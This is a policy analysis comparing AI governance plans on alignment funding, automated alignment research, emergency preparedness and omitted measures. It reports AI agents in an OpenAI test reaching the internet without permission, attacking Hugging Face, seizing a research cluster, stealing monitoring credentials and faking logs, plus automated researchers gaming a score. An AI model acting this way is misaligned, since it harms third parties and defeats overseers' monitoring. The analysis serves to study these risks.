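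An AI system that acts without permission poses a different problem from a thief because it already runs inside the developer's network, with the tools and connections its operators gave it. It can attack outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, without copying its own weights. RAND designed its security levels to prevent theft, but isolation, monitoring and limits on outgoing data would also make a model easier to contain. For this reason, the institute would test dangerous models in its secure facility. That protection would weaken once a company gave a model internet access to do useful work.

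### A version all four families could accept

The least controversial version would protect only the weights that a developer chooses to keep closed. Companies would meet SL-3 for their leading models, and the government would build a small SL-4 or SL-5 facility for the most dangerous ones. Diffusion supporters could accept this if developers remained free to release open models. Supporters of the other plans would want more, but all of them would be better off if criminals and disloyal employees could not steal a leading model.

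Someone would have to check that companies complied. RAND studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and concluded that such a system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. Inspections could also address much of Marsh's objection if companies had to tell the inspectors about large advances inside secure sites and let them confirm the reports. But Beijing would want its own inspectors, and supporters of an AI race would be reluctant to admit them.

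## Funding for alignment research

Funding alignment research requires less of rivals than letting each other's inspectors into secure data centres. Six of the eight plans supported it in the earlier comparison. The Institute for Progress adds conditional support, because three of its recommendations on other subjects mention alignment. Only *Superintelligence Strategy* still has no clear position. More plans therefore support alignment research than any of the other five measures, although only halt and slowdown plans support it unconditionally.

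### What the plans promise

An endorsement becomes a commitment when somebody names an amount, a payer and a date. Few of the planners do.

| Plan or authors | Operative words | Sum | Who pays or does the work | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | A research field with a "years-long track record" | None | Not named | Before the halt ends |
| *AI 2040*, as Astral Codex Ten describes it | "invest tens of billions of researcher-years" | Given in labour, not money | AI systems in guarded data centres | About 2040, or later if necessary |
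| Institute for Progress, on Noahpinion | "compute subsidies for alignment teams" | No separate amount | CAISI | None |
| Narayanan and Kapoor with the *AI 2027* authors, in Asterisk | "important to invest in research" | None | Not named | None |

ControlAI and Amodei ask mainly for time, and the White House plan does not connect its research on controlling AI with superintelligence.

Some of the same planners are much more specific about verification than about alignment research. The draft treaty makes its technical body responsible for research on monitoring chips and requires members to support it. The Institute for Progress devotes six recommendations to verification. Its $84 million budget for CAISI allots about $13 million to contracts and computing combined, so any subsidy for alignment teams would be small unless Congress provided more.

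### What the money would buy

People who think alignment is difficult but solvable want to fund methods for understanding and supervising AI. The joint essay in Asterisk gives four examples:

- keeping a model's written reasoning open to monitoring
- mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what the computations inside a model do
- scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly
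- the study of how a model's training carries over to new situations

Under *AI 2040*, AI systems would do most of the alignment research. Astral Codex Ten expresses hope that these systems would eventually replace today's models with a more mathematical kind of AI that people could prove is aligned.

Scher and colleagues would start by pausing AI development, and think that even five years might be too short. Their institute, MIRI, has changed its spending accordingly. It began with technical research on alignment, but started to move towards policy and communications in mid-2023. A donor with the same outlook might prefer to fund a campaign for a treaty rather than another laboratory.

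Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely less on alignment than on other controls, think the money should go toward making today's systems more reliable, for example by stopping them from inventing facts or obeying instructions hidden in a document. A government that wants to win an AI race has a similar interest, since its army could not depend on a model that an enemy could redirect with hidden text.

### Current spending

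Philanthropy has the best public figures. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists eleven funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
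| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | Under $30 million | $50–65 million |
| Total | About $550 million | About $1.8 billion |

These totals are probably too high for alignment research alone. They cover AI safety broadly, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme also includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. Several entries are best guesses. For example, the forecast for Longview is double what it gave in the first half of 2026.

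Spending has still grown greatly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* defines AI safety as research on reducing existential and similar risks from advanced AI. It cites an earlier estimate that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, and another by the philosopher Toby Ord that efforts to reduce AI risk received between $10 million and $50 million in 2020.

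Government money is harder to add up, partly because the budgets of CAISI and AISI also pay for testing. AISI leads the Alignment Project, an international coalition that funds research. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, is contributing $1 million for four projects, which will each receive up to $165,000 a year.

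Company spending on alignment research is the biggest unknown. American law requires developers to disclose little about how they divide their computing power. The Institute for Progress wants them to publish a breakdown by stage of training and type of work, but that would not necessarily show how much went to alignment. The boundary between safety work and product development is also unclear inside a company. Training a chatbot not to mislead customers, for example, is both.

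Spending on capabilities has no agreed definition either, but chip purchases give a sense of scale. Three Chinese companies placed an order for H20 chips worth about 29 times what the eleven funders gave in 2025. Replacing the world's stock of AI chips would cost nearly $700 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. Companies built up that stock over several years and use much of it to serve customers, but even a tenth of it would be worth more than a hundred times the philanthropic total for 2025.

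### Whether money or people are the limit

More money helps only if the field can use it. In a recent experiment, Anthropic paid human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, $1.8 billion would employ about 6,000 people full time for a year, but the whole field has perhaps a few thousand.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI could do some alignment research. They had Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small, freely available models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), giving in to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with something harmful) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

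For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, wrote up a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared their results. On each benchmark, their score was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero. The team rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities or copied behaviour from a stronger model.

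According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, automated researchers closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. Their methods also worked on benchmarks they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten alignment failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The automated researchers beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a human idea did not improve their results.

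Anthropic cautions that this is not really a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. There are other reasons for caution:

- The automated researchers' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores.
- On deception, the company reports 85 per cent for the automated researchers and 20 per cent for humans, but the human figure is an average of six people's proposals. The best automated method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.
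- On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's abilities, so the automated researchers had little to beat.

Each automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips for training. That is less than the $1,200 cost of eight hours of one person's time.

For failures that people can already measure, a lack of good measurements seems to limit research more than a lack of money or researchers does. People had to select and validate the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues note that their method cannot work on a failure too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The experiment did not test theoretical work or the supervision of superhuman systems, where a shortage of experienced people may still be the limit.

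### Whether safety work speeds up capabilities

Alignment research can make AI more useful, and revenue from a more useful product helps pay for the next model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. The technique began partly as safety research and helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Fixing several of the failures in Anthropic's study would also make AI more useful, since customers want a model that invents fewer facts. The company has released the software for its automated researchers, and somebody could presumably replace the safety benchmarks with tests of programming or mathematics.

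One reply is that companies will probably pay for improvements they can sell, whatever outside funders do. Public and charitable money would add less to capabilities if it funded work that companies neglect, such as tests for rare failures. Supporters of diffusion have less need to reply, because they want more reliable products anyway.

A halt would weaken the objection by preventing companies from using the gains to train larger models. But someone would have to decide which alignment research to allow. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts training methods that would significantly increase a model's general capabilities, and bars members from funding, teaching or publishing whatever its technical body prohibits. A method that makes models much better at carrying out their users' intentions could fall under that rule. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026),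 a paper on enforcing such bans, takes no position on where the boundary should be.

The objection is more serious for a slowdown in which companies keep improving and selling their models. Chen and colleagues worry that automated alignment research may advance more slowly than capabilities, because the hardest failures may appear only in tasks that last for days. If so, cheap automated research could widen the gap between capabilities and alignment research instead of closing it as intended.

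### False assurance and doubts about time

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how automated alignment research could fail even if no AI system sabotaged it. Much of the work has no clear standard of success, and human and AI checkers could miss the same systematic errors. A company might then train a more powerful model in the mistaken belief that it was aligned. An obvious failure would be safer, because the company would know it had no solution.

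Another result from Anthropic shows how a score could be misleading. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Opus 4.8, spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Training on only about 2,400 examples closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version after the company's full alignment training. Anthropic calls the short procedure roughly 15,000 times more efficient. But the audit may not measure much of what the full training achieves, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that same audit. The team also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study, mostly by automated researchers that resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

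Funders can reduce this danger by paying separate teams to look for faults in claimed solutions. Research that turns out to be wrong also does less harm if developers and governments follow the advice in Asterisk to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

Scher and colleagues doubt that the research can succeed in time, citing developers' failure to solve much easier problems, such as jailbreaks and reward hacking. Anthropic's study weakens this evidence a little, because its methods reduced both, though mostly in small models. It does not rebut their main argument that the hardest problems will probably appear only in AI so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. Even someone who accepts that argument has a reason to fund alignment research, because the halt might never end unless it succeeds.

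### Money without access

Researchers outside the AI companies also get less for their money. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, more than any of the four Canadian projects will receive in a year. Researchers can rent chips instead, and a university could repeat most of Anthropic's study with one chip and freely available models, but it could not repeat the test on Opus 4.8 because outsiders have no access to the early version.

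The Institute for Progress proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) fund alignment teams inside AI companies, which already have access to unreleased models. A company might respond by spending less of its own money on alignment, and outsiders wouldn't notice unless the spending figures were public. CAISI could instead offer computing power to companies that let outside researchers study their unreleased models in a secure facility.

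### Wide agreement on an undefined programme

Alignment research is the most widely supported measure in the plans and also the vaguest. It has wide support partly because it is easy to endorse and partly because the term can cover both a project to stop chatbots inventing facts and decades of work on mathematical theory.

A more specific programme could keep much of this support. It might pay for benchmarks for rare failures, independent attempts to break claimed solutions, and outside access to unreleased models. Supporters of diffusion would learn more about how AI fails, and governments in a slowdown would have better evidence before raising the limit on capabilities. Supporters of a halt would have a way to judge whether the field had built the track record they require. Supporters of a race would probably resist the outside access. Supporters of a halt and supporters of a slowdown could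 agree on the whole programme and still disagree about how long to wait for its results before allowing more powerful AI.

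## Emergency preparedness and resilience

AI systems could do serious harm before alignment research succeeds, and several plans include preparations for that. They group together two kinds of preparation that work differently. Readiness is the ability to respond to an AI emergency, through incident reports, authority to act, exercises, hotlines and ways to shut systems down. General resilience includes patching software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring disease and maintaining stockpiles.

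Resilience helps even if nobody realises that AI is involved. A company that screens its DNA orders can refuse to make part of a dangerous virus whether or not a chatbot helped the buyer. Preparedness, by contrast, depends on somebody noticing the emergency, because officials can't order a shutdown until they know which system to shut down.

The White House plan to prepare federal agencies for AI incidents is mostly about readiness, while the Institute for Progress's investments in defences against cyberattacks and biological threats are mostly about resilience. The comparison of eight plans counts both as emergency preparedness, although a government could do either without the other.

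### Planning for failed prevention

In a March 2026 paper, Mengesha argues that policy for the most advanced AI focuses on preventing harm and neglects how to respond when prevention fails. Leading developers have promised stronger safeguards for models that reach certain capabilities, and some have promised to withhold any such model that lacks those safeguards. But each developer plans only for its own models and sorts dangers into separate categories. According to Mengesha, none has a clear response to a model that copies itself out of the company's control but fails to improve itself, or to a cyberattack that also disables safety procedures in biology laboratories.

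Mengesha draws on published research and older fields rather than new data. International health rules require governments to report dangerous outbreaks by a deadline. Nuclear authorities share a scale for rating accidents, so they don't have to agree on terms during one. In the United States, a federal agency brings together the companies in each critical industry. Mengesha admits that AI incidents are harder to classify and may leave less time to respond, and that the older systems took decades of practice to build.

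The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation, and a company that failed to act as promised might forfeit a bond. A first version would need only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

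Mengesha's argument rests partly on experiments about climate change, in which players had to contribute enough together to avert a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Mengesha thinks AI companies and governments face the same problem and would prepare more if they could see one another's plans. A registry would let them see the plans, but they still wouldn't know how capable a model has to be before disaster follows, which is closer to what the players didn't know.

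Companies might also file impressive plans that they lack the means or intention to carry out, which might give officials a false sense of security. Mengesha acknowledges both problems. Exercises could expose a lack of means, but a company's intentions may stay unclear until a real emergency.

### Many defences or one chokepoint

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience in response to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They object that restricting access to AI relies on a single chokepoint. Controls on nuclear weapons are enforceable partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, in their view, because the main techniques are public, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. One discovery that made training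 much cheaper could undo the restrictions and leave a society that had relied on them unprepared.

A hypothetical example shows why a plan might spread its defences out. Suppose a single restriction keeps dangerous AI from 95 per cent of would-be attackers. If it fails, all of them get the AI. Now suppose instead that all the attackers have the AI, but their attacks must get past four separate defences, each of which stops half of the attacks that reach it. About 6 per cent of attacks succeed, and if one defence fails completely, the figure rises only to 12.5 per cent.

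Kapoor and Narayanan would defend against cyberattacks by paying people to report software flaws and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. To defend against biological attacks, they would screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. They point out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, and they became an important part of cyberdefence. They are a weaker precedent for AI agents, because they did not carry out whole attacks by themselves.

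Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition. They note that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines. They accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run by giving defenders time.

They blame the neglect of resilience on the weakness of ordinary American government. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and hospitals and utilities need help to act on warnings. Many people can delay or block this work. A president acting alone, by contrast, can restrict AI companies, and the restriction is morally satisfying because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk. Mengesha puts more weight on incentives. Everyone benefits from resilience, but those who slow down or pay for standby capacity bear the cost. If Mengesha is right, even a more competent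 government would have to pay or compel companies to prepare.

### When recovery is impossible

Resilience assumes that a society can survive an attack and repair the damage. With the four defences above, an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A country can tolerate that risk if a successful attack means a stolen database, but not if it means people permanently lose control to a superintelligence.

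The example also assumes that the defences fail independently. An adversary much smarter than the defenders could look for a weakness that all four share, or disable the computers that people need to organise a response. Someone who expects such an adversary can reasonably conclude that preparedness means being able to stop dangerous AI before anyone builds it, or at least while people can still switch it off. Scher and colleagues' treaty and MIRI's proposed "off switch" both follow this reasoning.

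The power to stop can also fail, because officials have to recognise the danger in time, know where the model is running and use equipment that the model can't interfere with. They can't recall a model once its weights are public. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to relying on one chokepoint therefore also applies to an off switch. Supporters of a halt could reply that this is a reason to stop earlier, but they would still benefit from screened DNA orders and patched software, which would close some routes of attack.

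### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards for the test and intended to keep the agents off the internet. The agents were mostly looking for a way to pass the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

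OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
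| 4–8 July | The agents cause an outage; OpenAI makes repairs and resumes testing | Security leaders, who do not know about the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI who recognises the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent | Hugging Face, law enforcement and the public |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping tests | OpenAI's security staff |
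| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI, which notifies Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack | The public |

Axios reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with its public models. The damage was small for an attack of this difficulty. People quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* said it would have taken a talented hacker a couple of weeks.

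Until 20 July, nobody outside OpenAI knew which company to order to stop. Hugging Face could lock the attackers out, and it complained to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint after OpenAI came forward. OpenAI told Business Standard that it had also informed law enforcement and other government authorities. California's emergency office later decided that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting under state law.

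Governments also had to rely on OpenAI for the details. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* whether OpenAI had seen earlier, similar incidents. The company published its full report five weeks after its first disclosure. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May warnings. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. State attorneys general had begun to demand records by late August, when Alabama's office issued a subpoena.

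### Which preparations would have helped

A rule agreed in advance could have stopped the test in June. Under Mengesha's registry, OpenAI might have promised to halt any test in which agents communicated without permission, and the on-call staff would not have had to decide whether to stop it. But somebody would first have had to imagine that scenario. Amodei's embedded evaluators might have noticed the warnings in May or June, as OpenAI's own employees did, but the evaluators would also have needed a duty to alert someone with the authority to stop the test.

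A shared channel between companies might have helped in July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, after a separate alert. Meanwhile, the agents had returned to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster. If a coordinator had asked every leading developer on 16 July to check its agents, OpenAI might have stopped them before they took over the cluster.

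General resilience mattered most at Hugging Face, where AI tools helped detect the intrusion. The company also used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This experience supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restricting open models, although AI companies could also approve emergency responders in advance. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

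A federal kill switch would have added little when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI began stopping its tests a day before it knew about the attack. According to CNA's *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers push kill switch*, two members of Congress responded with a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a developer loses control of a model. That power would matter more if a company refused to act. Senator Mark Warner's proposal to have the National Security Agency test powerful models before release would not have covered the main model in the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

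The draft treaty's cap on training would probably have prevented the incident. Even GPT-4 was well over the cap, and OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, the crisis communication in *Superintelligence Strategy* would have been useful mainly if the agents had attacked another country. Even then, Washington could not have explained the attack to Beijing until nine days after it began.

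The agents' behavior supports the halt camp's doubts about relying on emergency response. Axios reports that the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and METR found that they had faked parts of their activity logs. People still noticed and stopped them, but a more capable system might hide its activity better or disable the monitoring.

### Powers that outlast an emergency

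Kapoor and Narayanan worry that emergency controls on AI would become a "permanent expansion of government powers" over what people may build, publish and research. They consider a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A kill-switch law passed by Congress that applied only after a model had escaped would not be very extraordinary by these criteria, whereas an executive order against releasing new models would meet all three.

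The historical precedents are mixed. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions. After terrorists began using dynamite, however, Americans accepted a lasting expansion of government surveillance.

Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers off their list because of the same worry. A president might also influence the evidence for an emergency, because the White House has asked the official testers to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

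A law could make emergency powers less dangerous by defining what counts as an emergency and making every order expire unless Congress or a court renews it. The draft treaty similarly limits emergency changes to thirty days. But most of its restrictions have no deadline, because its supporters expect the danger from AI to last until researchers solve alignment.

Supporters of all four families of plans could probably accept joint exercises, a shared emergency contact list and better-defended hospitals. They would disagree about when to lift a shutdown. Supporters of diffusion would want the model back in use once engineers had fixed the fault, and supporters of a race would worry about how far China had advanced in the meantime. Supporters of a slowdown would want evidence that the repair worked. Supporters of a halt might want the model to stay off permanently.

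## Measures that almost no plan contains

Plans that share authors and sources may also omit the same measures. Comparing the eight plans with other people's lists of measures is one way to find such gaps. The results apply only to these eight plans, since other writers on AI have discussed all the measures below.

### Four outside lists

In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", the philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in about ten years. Governments would have to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another about new weapons, autocrats who rule with the help of AI, claims to resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. They think people can leave some of these problems to helpful superintelligent AI, but that others will come too early for that.

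Their paper set the agenda for much of the work at Forethought, a research organisation. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* lists eight projects that somebody could start now, including a body to make deals with AI systems and an institute for space governance.

In July 2026 four researchers, among them the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, released a short statement calling for more research on the economics of very powerful AI and for policies that make AI complement human workers. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 people signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported two days later that the number was approaching 2,000.

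In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), religious, labour and political groups demand labels on AI-generated content, no legal personhood for AI and criminal penalties for some executives. They also want broadly shared prosperity and democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work and society. The declaration has 33 principles, and its signers range from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice.

None of these lists is fully independent of the plans. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, helped to coordinate the declaration. The institute also organised the verification workshop attended by Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2040*. The law firm CMS reports in *We Must Act Now* (2026) that the economists' statement was signed by Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Jack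 Clark of Anthropic. Comparing the lists with the plans would not reveal a danger that all these people missed, such as the hidden flaw in official tests in the invented payoff example.

### What the eight plans contain

The outside lists suggest seven candidates. This count excludes labels, because they mostly concern products already on sale, and criminal penalties, because they are a way to enforce other measures.

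| Candidate | Where it appears in the eight plans |
|---|---|
| Treatment of AI systems that may have interests | *AI 2040*: an appendix on AI welfare, and readiness to trade with AI systems that escape |
| Safeguards against a seizure of power through AI | Draft treaty: time to build institutions before anyone has superintelligence. *AI 2040*: AI that refuses to help with a coup. Narayanan and Kapoor: no restrictions that concentrate AI in a few hands |
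| A role for other countries | Draft treaty: membership, and perhaps a later seat on the Executive Council. *AI 2040*: observers with a share of the benefits. Amodei: coordination among democracies |
| Income and work after automation | *AI 2040*: a payment to every citizen. Draft treaty: unemployment as a problem to address before lifting the halt. Narayanan and Kapoor: protection of fair labour markets |
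| Democratic consent to the plan itself | Narayanan and Kapoor, in part: no restrictions based on beliefs that reasonable people reject |
| What to do if the plan fails halfway | *AI 2040*: other plans in outline. Draft treaty: the choice leaders might face, without an answer |
| Governance of space and other new resources | *AI 2040*: an epilogue and a supplement |

Each of the seven candidate measures appears, at least in part, in one or more of the eight plans, and six appear in *AI 2040*. The table is weaker evidence about what a plan omits, because a plan not named in a row may still address the subject. *AI 2040* and the draft treaty appear so often partly because the evidence is fullest for them.

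Other countries can join both the draft treaty and Plan A, but would have little say in either. Scher and colleagues keep the treaty's Executive Council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Astral Codex Ten calls the observers' role in Plan A "a nice gesture", on the grounds that no other country can do much with AI. But Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped alone, the next country might catch up within a couple of years. Both plans would control the chip supply to prevent this, but that control depends partly on factories in Taiwan.

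Safeguards against a seizure of power are also mostly indirect. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, because AI could replace human workers and give a few people a large lead in capabilities. Axios reports that Plan A would spread power across more companies and countries. Forethought makes a more specific proposal, which is to test models for secret loyalties, meaning hidden goals that make a model serve one person or group. It also wants AI researchers to agree in advance on what they would refuse to do for a company or government, because they will lose most of their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs. Official testers such as CAISI could run the loyalty tests, but a president planning to misuse AI would have a reason to stop them.

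### Blind spot or considered exclusion

An omission is a blind spot if the planners never thought of a measure that their plan needs. It is a considered exclusion if they thought of the measure and had a reason to leave it out. Three questions help to tell which it is:

1. Did the authors know about the measure before they published? A citation, an appendix or an earlier article can show that they did.
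2. Did they give a reason for leaving it out, or does the plan's stated scope imply one?
3. Would the plan work less well without the measure, if its own assumptions are correct?

An omission is probably a blind spot if a plan's authors didn't know about the measure, the plan gives no reason for excluding it, and the plan would work better with it. If the authors knew about the measure and gave a poor reason for excluding it, they made a mistake, but readers can see the reason and dispute it. If the plan would work as well without the measure, the omission does no harm. For example, the White House plan doesn't try to deal with superintelligence, so it doesn't need rules for sharing out distant galaxies.

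Schmidt signed the economists' statement sixteen months after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, so his signature doesn't show what he had considered while writing the paper. The absence of a measure from a plan doesn't show whether its writers considered it either, and the simplest check is to ask them.

The report by Fist and colleagues is a clear case for the second question. Its title limits it to automated AI R&D, and none of its seven areas concerns income, AI welfare or space. Fist and colleagues state this scope openly, though a reader may wish it were wider.

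"Low priority" is a harder reason to judge. Suppose one planner puts the chance of an AI takeover at 60 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. Rules for sharing wealth matter mainly if people stay in control, which the first planner considers 40 per cent likely and the second 99 per cent. All else being equal, the rules are worth about 0.4 times as much to the first planner as to the second. If the first planner's estimate of a takeover rose to 90 per cent, they would be worth about a tenth as much. A planner who fears a takeover can therefore justify putting these measures second, but can justify ignoring them only if nearly certain of a takeover or if the measures are expensive.

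### AI systems with interests

Forethought argues for making deals with AI systems mainly on safety grounds. A company might build a model that is misaligned but too weak to take over. If nobody notices the misalignment, the model's successors might take over. The company could offer the model a reward for admitting that it is misaligned and helping with alignment research, but the model would need a reason to believe the offer. Forethought therefore proposes an independent organisation that never lies to AI systems, keeps small promises to them in public, and holds money on their behalf. A reputation for keeping promises takes time to build, so the organisation would have to start before anyone needed it.

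There is also a moral argument, which applies most strongly to *AI 2040*. In that scenario, billions of AI systems as capable as the most gifted people work in data centres they can't leave, and researchers deliberately make some of them misaligned to study them. If these systems can suffer, the plan could cause suffering on an enormous scale. The AI Futures Project knew about the problem, because its plan includes an appendix on AI welfare. One reader notes in a forum discussion that the appendix places the subject inside the larger system of control.

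Planners can defend leaving the subject out on political grounds. The declaration's signers reject legal personhood for AI and don't want anyone to design AI that deserves it. A planner who proposed legally binding contracts with AI systems could lose the signers' support for other measures, such as independent oversight. Giving AI systems money and rights might also help them gain power. The question is less urgent under a halt because developers would not build more capable systems, but existing models would keep running.

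A small version of Forethought's proposal might provoke much less political opposition. A human custodian could hold the money and pay it out as promised without any court treating the AI system as a person. Companies could also promise not to deceive their models, with exceptions for safety tests that work only if the model doesn't recognise them.

### Income and work

In Astral Codex Ten's description of Plan A, AI systems soon become capable of taking most white-collar jobs. The government pays every citizen a dividend of $25,000 a year in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. For about 340 million people, the 2033 dividend would cost $8.5 trillion a year, more than the federal government spends today. In the scenario, extremely fast economic growth makes this affordable. If people lost their jobs before that growth arrived, the government would need another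 source of money.

A dividend would also leave some objections unanswered. In a statement attached to the declaration, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American trade union federation, calls work an essential element of human dignity. It wants workers to have stronger bargaining rights and a say in how companies develop AI, and a payment would provide neither. People in poorer countries might receive no payment. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* proposes a global dividend to share AI wealth more widely. Plan A promises other countries a share, but they would have little power to insist on it.

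A security plan has good reason to leave these questions out, because economists and finance ministries know more about taxes and benefits than people who design chip registries. A government could also start making payments fairly quickly, whereas inspectors can't quickly reconstruct years of missing chip records. The case for leaving out ownership is weaker, because people who have already become very rich from AI would have more power to resist sharing the gains.

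It is weaker still for plans that depend on public support over many years. Voters who lost their jobs under a managed slowdown could elect a government that abandoned it. Such a plan doesn't need to include a design for the dividend, but it should specify who will produce one and by when.

### Space and other new resources

Forethought gives several reasons to plan for space now. Companies may put data centres in orbit, which could affect whether a treaty on AI is feasible. Whoever first builds self-replicating industry beyond Earth might gain a permanent advantage without using force. Nearly all the resources people could ever use are outside the solar system, and early decisions about them may be hard to reverse. Forethought's tentative ideas include sharing the solar system's resources equally among everyone alive, with some held back for future generations. It also suggests a moratorium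 on interstellar travel, perhaps until 2100.

Space is the best-documented deliberate omission in the eight plans. *AI 2040* covers it only in an epilogue and a supplement. Astral Codex Ten explains that it was kept out of the main text for fear that policymakers in Washington would "get weirded out" by auctions for galaxies. It is also reasonable to leave space out as a low priority, since Forethought itself is much less confident about it than about its other projects.

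Orbital data centres are a more practical concern than galaxies because they could appear while a chip agreement was in force, and inspectors couldn't easily visit them. A plan could require owners to register any AI chips they launch and to let inspectors check the chips first. This would meet little political opposition.

### Failure and consent

A fallback matters most when a plan's proponents expect its agreement to be fragile. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty might fail. Leaders might then have to choose between letting a secret project reach superintelligence first and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. The researchers don't say how leaders should choose.

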